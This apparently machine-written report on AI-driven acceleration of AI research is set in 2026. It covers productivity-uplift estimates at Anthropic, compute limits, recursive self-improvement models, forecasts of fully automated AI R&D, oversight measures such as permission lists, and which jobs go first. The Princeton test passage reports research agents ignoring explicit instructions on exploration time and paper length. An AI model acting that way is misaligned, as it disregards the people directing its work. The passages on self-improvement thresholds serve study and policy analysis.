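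In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributor-days contained work that would have taken at least 24 hours unassisted, more than anyone could do by hand in a day. In the second half of 2025, the share was about 1% of 1,000 contributor-days, and the increase since then is too large to be chance. The share was 2% in the second quarter of 2025, but that is a less reliable baseline because it represents only about two of 101 contributor-days.

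An engineer who produces 24 hours' worth of code in an eight-hour day is doing the day's tasks at least three times as fast. But about three-quarters of days contained under 12 hours' worth. These ratios aren't estimates of uplift, because engineers also spend part of the day on reviews, meetings and planning, which the study didn't count.

Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three AI judges' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The judges agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the share in any one quarter. The contributors were building a software product, which involves less open-ended experimentation than AI research does.

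### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code at Anthropic rose eightfold between the period before the company had coding agents and the second quarter of 2026. Daily output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so using a different baseline year from that period makes little difference. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much AI increases researchers' productivity.

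Kwa starts with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so N doesn't change. If C rises by a factor of M, uplift is M^β. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The same formula applies to METR's engineer, whose pull requests doubled. They took up half the day, so value rose by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41.

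Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work at 1. That may be wrong. If code is useless without more thinking to go with it, the elasticity is lower, and if researchers can run a quick experiment instead of reasoning a question through, it is higher. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

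Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y, C, N and β mean the same as before. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is that elasticity converted to the form the equation uses. For example, ρ is −1 when σ is 0.5, and 0.5 when σ is 2. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas.

A researcher who divides time so as to produce the most research will then have an uplift, U, of:

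U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is how many times more code the researcher writes per hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published g, but a second equation, M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), links it to M, the eightfold rise in total code. Together, the two equations give both g and U for any elasticity σ. If σ is 2, for instance, they reduce to U = 0.5g + 0.5 and 8 = g²/U, so g is about 4.8 and the uplift U is about 2.9.

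| Elasticity (σ) | Code per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Uplift is nearly the same in all three cases, although researchers divide their working day very differently. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers cut their coding time by two-thirds. They still produce eight times as much code, which implies that AI has made them 23 times as fast at coding. Most of their gain comes from the hours they free for other work. With an elasticity of 2, researchers spend nearly the whole day coding. They need a speedup of only 4.8 to produce the same amount of code, but they benefit from it for most of the day.

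The two effects cancel almost exactly by coincidence. For elasticities near 1, the change in uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, close to the eightfold rise in code output. If code output had risen twentyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 with an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if the amount of code keeps growing.

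The answer also depends heavily on β. Kwa chose a half because that was roughly the median of the values people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, uplift would be 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and 4 if they had spent two-thirds. A survey of how Anthropic's researchers used their time in 2024 would be more useful than a better estimate of the elasticity.

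### Why the true figure could be lower

Kwa's first calculation treats every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be serious, and routine lines tend to be less valuable. A version of the model with both kinds of code gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, if routine code took 30 to 90% of coding time before AI.

AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, ten of the programmers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. This estimate is rough (the confidence interval is 1.22 to 2.57) and comes from much older models. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would amount to about 4.4 times as much real code. The version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of roughly 1.8 to 2.1.

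Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, though the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. Even if the first 2.5-fold increase was all padding and the later growth was real, Anthropic would still have 3.2 times as much useful code per person as before. Using that figure, the Cobb-Douglas model would put uplift at about 1.8.

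Some of the extra code may add things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. The CES formula already allows for extra code being worth less, but researchers may write more of this code than the formula predicts. The code still has some value, since researchers choose to write it. If a sensible person does a chore only once AI makes it 25 times as fast, an hour of doing that chore by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of ordinary coding.

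However, people don't always spend their time sensibly. Directing agents can be more enjoyable than planning an experiment, and if a researcher codes for fun, the model would wrongly count that as evidence that code is valuable. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one bad incentive. Kwa still expects this distortion to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

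Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who also worked on the first trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. Under Cobb-Douglas, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries about the average, because Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the past year and a few prolific people can raise the mean.

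### Why it could be higher

All of these estimates assume that AI helps only with coding, but researchers also use it to analyse results and talk through ideas. If AI made researchers just 1.3 times as productive in the rest of their work, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.22. The eightfold figure was also an average for a quarter in which output was still climbing. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

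The same formula can be used to check Anthropic's poll. Staff answered the poll in March, during the quarter when code per person was 5.8 times the old level. That increase alone would account for an uplift of about 2.4. For the true uplift to be 4, AI would also have had to make everything except coding nearly three times as productive. That seems unlikely, because in Anthropic's own test the models rarely improved on a researcher's good decisions.

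An uplift of 1.5 to 3 fits the evidence from the first half of 2026 better than an uplift of 4. The uplift has probably risen since, because Anthropic's staff now have stronger models and Claude writes a larger share of the code. But no one has published a measurement for the autumn that is better than the Slack polls.

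## When AI research could run without its human staff

Doubling researcher uplift does not double the pace of research, because experiments must still wait for compute. Testing a change to a model's design, for instance, usually means training one model with the change and another without it.

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guessed that having 900 times the labour would make AI progress only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said experiments already had to wait for compute.

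The interviewees also described ways to get more from the same chips. AI copies could catch subtle bugs, stop failing runs early and test more ideas at small scale, where writing the code often costs more than running it. But small tests can mislead, because a method that works for large models may not work for small ones. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. The interviews date from March 2024, when AI could do far less of this work, so the 2-to-20 range is based on guesses about a distant scenario.

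### From uplift to research pace

Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, uses a rough formula for how labour and compute combine:

Pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is researcher uplift and C is how many times more compute the lab has for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling only the uplift multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Under this formula, unlike in the ten-week project described earlier, the pace has no ceiling, because researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better.

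An uplift of 2.83, Kwa's first estimate for Anthropic, multiplies the pace by about 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. However, Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and finds a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labour | Pace if uplift is 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
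| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 |

The formula covers only research into better methods. Labs also make progress by using more compute to train each model, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs. On that split, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. He thinks doubling would take an uplift of about 8 under the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

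Growth in compute also speeds up research. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research effort by about 1.6. If a lab had eight times as much compute in two years and an uplift of 3.5, its research effort would be about five times what it is now, with only a doubling due to AI assistance. Some of the extra effort would be needed just to keep progress steady, since the easier improvements tend to come first.

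If a lab lost half its research labour, the formula implies that its pace would fall by only 32%, or by 19% if the exponent were 0.3. The more compute limits research, the less a lab slows down when it cuts staff. This assumes that AI can do every part of the job at least passably. A lab that dismissed everyone who could tell a good experiment from a bad one would waste compute, its scarcest resource, on bad experiments.

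### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic judged that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. It said the gains came mostly from faster engineering and less from better research judgement. Kwa's uplift estimate is compatible with Anthropic's assessment because it implies a speedup of less than 2x.

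Anthropic also estimated that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was 4, the figure from its staff poll, doubling would take an uplift of 40. For 40 to be right in Greenblatt's fuller calculation, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which is below even his low case. He was very sceptical, but allowed that Anthropic might have meant the weaker claim that its staff's loose poll answers would have to reach 40.

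SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report treated a doubling of the pace from before AI assistance as the point where self-improvement may become a problem. Anthropic judged that it had not reached that point. But according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

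Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model as well below the company's researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends". Less than two weeks later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Both statements could be true if the trend was getting steeper.

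METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate of this acceleration. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Infobae reports. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

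If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, but a doubling is well within the uncertainty, so in November it was hard for anyone to be confident about which side of its threshold Anthropic was on. The company's documentation for Mythos 5.2 kept it below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi objected that no one could be confident in that conclusion given METR's estimate. According to his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

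METR's figure also gives a check on uplift. A pace of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of about 3.7 in Greenblatt's fuller calculation, or 2.8 to 11 with his other exponents. An uplift of 3.7 would be more than the evidence supports for the first half of the year but far less than the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The check is weak because nobody has measured the exponents well.

The estimate has other problems. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post carried by ETV Bharat, saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could show rivals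 how to go faster.

Anthropic achieved this pace with its researchers still at work. People there told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and seldom through AI working fully on its own. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make on its own the most important contributions to training a model. So a lab that has doubled its pace could still stall without its staff.

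### When faster research makes research faster still

Once AI does all the research labour, improving the AI also improves the research workforce. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Economists and forecasters describe this with a number called r.

Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a lab gets from a fixed set of chips. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. Cumulative research input is all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

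Suppose that the chips are fixed, that AI does all the work and, for the moment, that experiments need no compute. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The AI researchers work until they have doubled the total research ever done.
2. Software efficiency doubles r times, so the same chips can run 2^r times as many researchers.
3. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research as the last doubling did.
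4. If r is 1, there are twice as many researchers for twice the work, so the second doubling takes as long as the first. If r is above 1, it takes less time, and if r is below 1, it takes more.

Experiments need compute, so research speed grows more slowly than the number of researchers. If labour has the exponent a, multiplying the number of researchers by 2^r multiplies the speed of research by only 2^(a × r). Progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1, so r has to be above 2 when a is 0.5, and above about 1.8 when a is 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula.

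In a lab where a is 0.5 and the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months, the length of later doublings depends on r. If r is 3, the first doubling makes research 2.83 times as fast, while the next doubling requires only twice as much research. The next three doublings therefore take about 8.5 months, 6 months and a little over 4 months. If r is 1.2, the first doubling makes research only 1.5 times as fast, so the next two take about 16 and 21 months. The AI still improves in this case, but ever more slowly unless somebody buys more chips.

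Both labs are fully automated. The value of r therefore doesn't determine whether an AI company still needs researchers, but it strongly affects how quickly AI might automate other professions.

The model also leaves out the physical limit that software efficiency must have, which means the doublings can't keep getting shorter forever. It leaves out hardware too, although labs buy more chips and AI might help design better ones. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points to work by Tom Davidson and co-authors on feedback that includes automated hardware research. Such feedback could sustain an acceleration even if software alone would not, though building chips and factories takes longer than changing code.

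### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research input. Lermen cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every 8 months. If research input doubles every 12 months, software efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of input, so r is 1.5. The confidence interval for the 8-month estimate is 5 to 14 months, which gives an r between 0.9 and 2.4. If research input instead doubles every 6 months, all of these values of r halve.

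Nobody has a good measure of research input. Headcount leaves out experiment compute, which has grown very quickly, and counts a star researcher the same as a new graduate. If part of past progress came from extra compute, a calculation based on headcount alone overstates the researchers' contribution, and the resulting estimate of r is too high for a lab with a fixed number of chips.

Epoch AI has estimated returns to research in several kinds of software, including chess engines and computer vision. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. Greenblatt called this work pretty good but regretted that it didn't directly study language models, in a reply to deep, a pseudonymous forum commenter who had reanalysed it. Chess programs have one clear measure of success and decades of records. Improvements to a language model may be easier or harder to find, and the chess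 results can't show which.

Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of about 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If this r refers to all research inputs and a is 0.55, then a × r is about 0.66, and progress with fixed chips would slow down. If it refers to labour alone and already allows for scarce compute, progress would speed up as long as r exceeds 1, and 1.2 is just above that. So whether the central estimate implies a slowdown depends on how much it already allows for scarce compute.

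The value of r is uncertain, but Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into one. Gaining three years of progress this way doesn't require the loop to sustain itself for long. The amount of research labour could jump when AI takes over from people, and the lab would then make rapid progress for a while even if each later doubling took longer.

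### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Greenblatt's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. If the true elasticity is lower, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research when compute is fixed, and the formula leaves this limit out. The table below applies the CES formula from the previous section to labour and compute, with a weight of 0.45 on compute. It shows how fast research would go with fixed compute and either 900 times as much labour, as in the Forethought interviews, or an unlimited amount.

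| Elasticity between labour and compute | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.7 | 5.5 times | 6.4 times |
| 0.8 | 11 times | 24 times |
| 0.9 | 22 times | about 1,300 times |
| 1 | 42 times | no limit |

The interviewees' guesses of 2 to 20 fit elasticities between about 0.5 and 0.9. The true elasticity could be somewhat higher than the guesses suggest, because 30 copies of a researcher have to coordinate and so get less done than one researcher working 30 times as long. Near the bottom of the table, a small error in the elasticity makes a very large difference, and nobody can measure it accurately enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9.

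The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using about a decade of data on staff numbers and compute at four AI companies. Their first method gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let AI labour replace most of the compute. Their second method accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, and gave an elasticity of about zero, meaning extra labour without extra compute would achieve almost nothing. The data were patchy and partly guesswork. The choice between the methods depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, which the Forethought interviewees also disagreed about.

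*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, describes an imaginary company with as much total compute as a current AI lab, but far fewer researchers and much less time to use it. Most people would expect this company to make much less progress than the lab. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect much more progress from a lab whose researchers are far more numerous and far faster than today's.

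The comparison is a good reason to doubt that compute is all that matters, but it doesn't quite show that the gain from more research labor would be as large as the loss from less. A restaurant with ten stoves would serve fewer meals with one cook than with ten, but a hundred cooks wouldn't serve many more than ten would. Labs choose how many people to hire for the compute they have, so today's labs may be more like the restaurant with ten cooks than the restaurant with one.

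Anthropic seems to expect compute to remain the limit. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its description of a future in which AI builds itself at a pace "determined entirely by the availability of compute". METR saw no evidence of a major shortage of compute, data or new methods that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis, and METR had little confidence in the conclusion because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the review.

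### Forecasts of full automation

AI company insiders know the research best, but they also gain when investors believe in it. Lermen reports that in March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated multi-agent research system by 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had met the intern target by its own definition. The 2028 date is a company goal as much as a forecast. OpenAI can make it more likely to be met by directing money and staff towards it, but a company also has reasons to choose an ambitious goal and keep it after the evidence weakens.

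In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) gives the figure as more than 60% and describes systems *capable* of fully autonomous research. A lab could have such systems and still keep its researchers, because the researchers improved the results or because nobody trusted the systems to work alone. Clark had an obvious interest in the value of Anthropic, which sold shares to the public six months later. But predictions like this also invite regulation, so that interest is unlikely to fully explain his estimate.

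Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away" (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). His estimate is too vague to be evidence for or against a date in 2028.

Severin Field and co-authors interviewed 25 leading researchers from industry and academia and published the results in 2026. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen, and at least one expected AI to make only its first non-trivial contributions within one to two years. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The academics have less of a financial stake, but they also don't see the companies' unreleased models. The interviews are evidence that experts take the possibility seriously, but they don't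 help much in predicting when it will happen.

Greenblatt, who doesn't work for an AI company, responded to Anthropic's poll with a median of five years, or around 2031, for AI to match human researchers at AI research and development. He said he would halve that if he came to believe that uplift was really fourfold. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If so, METR's figure of 1.9 times is a reason for him to expect this sooner. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will improve at choosing research directions as quickly as it has at coding, but there is much less evidence about its judgement than about its coding.

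In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan replied to the faster forecasts. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also argue that AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are.

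The first part of this reply fits the evidence from inside the labs. Agents did best where people had supplied a way to score the result, and METR's index consists of such tasks. The second part applies least to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own tools, adopt new models before their customers can, and have no licensing board to satisfy. If the need for organisational change slows automation, it protects their own research staff the least.

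The forecasts make full automation by the end of 2028 a serious possibility but not the expected outcome. The two people who named that year work for companies trying to bring it about, and the main independent forecast, at the time it was made, gave a date several years later. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI still needed help with about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Two more years of gains like this year's could let agents do such tasks without help and still not make them good at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

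### How anyone would know

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of automation in March 2026, drawing on experiments, staff surveys, operational records and company accounts. They advise using several together because each can mislead. For example, they suggest that a fall in the number of researchers would point to more automation, but Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold while Claude took over writing most of the company's code.

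The measure closest to the definition of full automation compares how well people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI do the same research tasks. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, the people no longer add anything to those tasks. The test is expensive because it needs skilled researchers as participants. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen, and the long, ambiguous projects that are most likely to still need a person are the hardest to include.

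Several of the other measures could come from a company's ordinary records:

- **Researchers' time**, tracked by software, would show whether people have moved from doing research to checking it.
- **The split of compute** between training, experiments and running AI agents internally should shift towards the agents as they take over work.
- **Compute's share of research spending** should rise as a lab relies more on chips and less on salaries, though it would also rise if chips became more expensive.
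- **Permission lists** record which actions AI may take without a person's approval.
- **Surveys about major decisions** ask how far AI influenced the choice of research agenda, the start of a large training run or the release of a model.

The last two are the best evidence of whether the research still needs its staff. Letting an AI start a large training run without asking anyone would be a much stronger sign of automation than another rise in the share of code Claude writes. But a company might, for legal reasons, have a person sign off on every decision long after that person had stopped changing any of them. A record of how often people overrule the AI, and whether the research goes better when they do, would help show whether they still contribute to the decisions.

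METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, recommends larger staff surveys with better wording and finer answer options, along with evidence that would reveal acceleration sooner. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", which tests AI on problems that people have already worked hard to optimise. It tracks how results improve as spending rises, including spending on compute for experiments. Unlike the code in Anthropic's speed test, these problems have few easy inefficiencies left to remove, but the method still requires problems whose solutions can be scored.

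### Amodei's waiting period

Governments could also slow full automation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the delay would give researchers more time to test the model for safety and improve security. Amodei also wants people to remain involved in developing AI.

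Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. It has separately delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports criticism from AI safety experts who think the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, and from Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

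At the current pace, the wait would slow research only slightly, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose a lab produces a new model every four months, and each one makes research 15% faster than the last. With a 90-day wait, the lab would go without that gain about three-quarters of the time, so its average pace would be about 10% lower. A 14-day wait would reduce the average pace by between 1 and 2%.

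The wait would matter much more if r were high. AI researchers who could build a much better successor in three weeks would still have to wait two or three months before it could join the work, so the loop could run at most four to six times a year. The effect of the wait would depend heavily on what counts as a much stronger model, since a lab might avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements that each fell below the limit.

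Making a lab wait before using its newest model wouldn't by itself preserve many research jobs, because the lab could still replace staff with the previous model. A requirement to keep people involved might protect the jobs of those who test models and approve their use, but a company that now employs thousands could comply by keeping a few dozen of them.

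## Which jobs would be replaced first

Some people expect AI researchers to be among the first skilled workers to lose their jobs to AI. They give four reasons: computers can check the results of AI research, the work is already digital, the researchers' employers own the models, and the researchers help to automate their own jobs. If this is right, AI companies would cut staff before law firms and banks did, and other professions would get some warning.

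### Why AI researchers might go early

Automatic checking matters because an AI system can practise a task thousands of times if nobody has to grade each attempt. That works for making a training program faster, since a computer can time each run, but much of AI research has no automatic score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on this kind of research. A team based at Princeton took two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and AI credits to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

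The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of their AI credits unspent. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the test, also acknowledge that their known scepticism could have influenced it. Even so, the agents failed at the parts of research that have no automatic score, so the first reason applies much better to research engineering than to research as a whole.

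Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in his newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that expecting substantial automation of AI research soon requires believing, among other things, that a great deal of the work reduces to software engineering. If it does, AI researchers are easier to replace than nurses or electricians, but that doesn't set them apart from accountants and lawyers, who also work at a computer all day.

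AI companies have a short head start in automating their own work because they own the models. OpenAI gave its staff GPT-6 Astra weeks before customers could use it, but that lead is small when forecasts of full automation differ by years. Owning the records of the work probably matters more. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka points out in a post published alongside *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that labs could collect everything their researchers type and train models to imitate it. A law firm would need a model developer's help to do the same, and would have to protect its clients' secrets.

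AI researchers also help unusually well with automating their own work, since building these tools is their job and they notice when the tools fail. However, AI companies can buy similar help from other professions. Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks for AI and licenses more than 50,000 of these tasks in over 30 fields, according to its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Such help can be cheap. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that freelancers received an average of $41 for each old work sample they gave to the Remote Labor Index.

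Paleka gives a better reason to expect AI research to be automated early, which is that AI companies want to automate it most. In 2025 he argued that everyone serious about winning the AI race was trying to automate AI research, and had little reason to automate any other job except to raise or earn money. He expected research automation to advance steadily because the companies would work on it continuously. Teachers and novelists would notice less at first, then see a more abrupt change once the companies had finished with research and turned to other work. He expected a year or two in which public models would perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

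The exception for earning money has turned out to be large. In June 2026 OpenAI gave Codex new tools for share investing, banking and sales, and said legal and corporate finance tools would follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plans AI Tools for Finance, Legal in Race With Anthropic* (2026). Well-paid professions are therefore unlikely to get the quiet period Paleka described, although teachers and novelists still might.

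### The case for ordinary office work going first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI would be able to do most other jobs before it could do all of a researcher's job, because research requires such a wide range of skills. As an example, they took 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six of them, including just one of the five most important, need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies.

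Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who don't handle tissue samples. But both have to keep long projects on track and work with other people. The agents in the Princeton test had trouble keeping long projects on track, and they ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be. Agents that ignore such instructions would also struggle in an ordinary office, but many office tasks are short enough that this would do less damage.

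Erdil and Barnett also argue that automating labour in general would be worth more than automating research. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that replaced a twentieth of all labour would save about as much in wages as AI that replaced every researcher. They add that a company captures only a small part of the benefit of its own research, which weakens the incentive to automate it.

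These figures are a good guide to where most job losses would occur. Anthropic employed 5,300 people in September, so dismissing them all would barely change national employment figures. The figures are a weaker guide to which jobs would go first, because an AI company cares more about its own gains than the whole economy's. Better training methods help it sell better models and stay ahead of rivals. It can also automate its own research and other companies' work at the same time, since the same agent can write research code and build spreadsheets for a bank.

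Jobs in AI research would not all disappear before those in other skilled professions, or all after them. Some research engineers may be replaced before most barristers, because implementing an experiment that someone else has specified is easier to automate than arguing in court. But research directors may outlast junior bank analysts, since choosing a lab's research agenda is harder to automate than compiling figures.

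### Researchers, infrastructure engineers and sales staff

In a widely repeated remark, an unnamed OpenAI researcher reportedly predicted that AI would replace researchers inside the labs first, infrastructure engineers later and sales staff last. Yuchen Jin, chief technology officer of the start-up Hyperbolic Labs, relayed the remark on X, according to The News International's *AI may replace researchers before engineers or sales*. The remark is second-hand, and nobody knows how many of the researcher's colleagues would agree.

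Jin argued that most research follows predictable patterns, while infrastructure is full of odd cases and customised code absent from models' training data, and mistakes there are expensive. He made an exception for the best researchers, who he said redefine the problem.

Jack Clark of Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. In his newsletter, Import AI, he is very confident that AI will keep automating engineering, but he sees little evidence that it can produce the big insights that change a field. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 similarly thought that forming hypotheses and interpreting results would be hardest to automate, and that coding and debugging would be easiest. They were unsure how hard it would be to automate the organisation of large training runs, partly because the details rarely appear in the text that models learn from.

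OpenAI's figures from October suggest that both men are partly right, because its agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at building research infrastructure or writing code for the systems that run finished models. An infrastructure engineer who mostly watches training runs is therefore in a weaker position than one who maintains the service that customers use. Researchers who turn other people's plans into working experiments are likewise in a weaker position than those who decide which experiments get scarce compute, because agents have improved most at the first kind of work and still do the second badly.

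Sales jobs will probably last longer than most, because many business customers want to negotiate with a person they trust. The paperwork behind a sale has also proved hard for AI. Alongside its main results, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a test of revenue operations, which includes updating business records and following internal controls. The best agent completed 18.4% of the tasks on its first attempt. But companies might still need fewer salespeople, because each one could handle more customers if agents prepared the proposals and answered routine questions.

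### Managers

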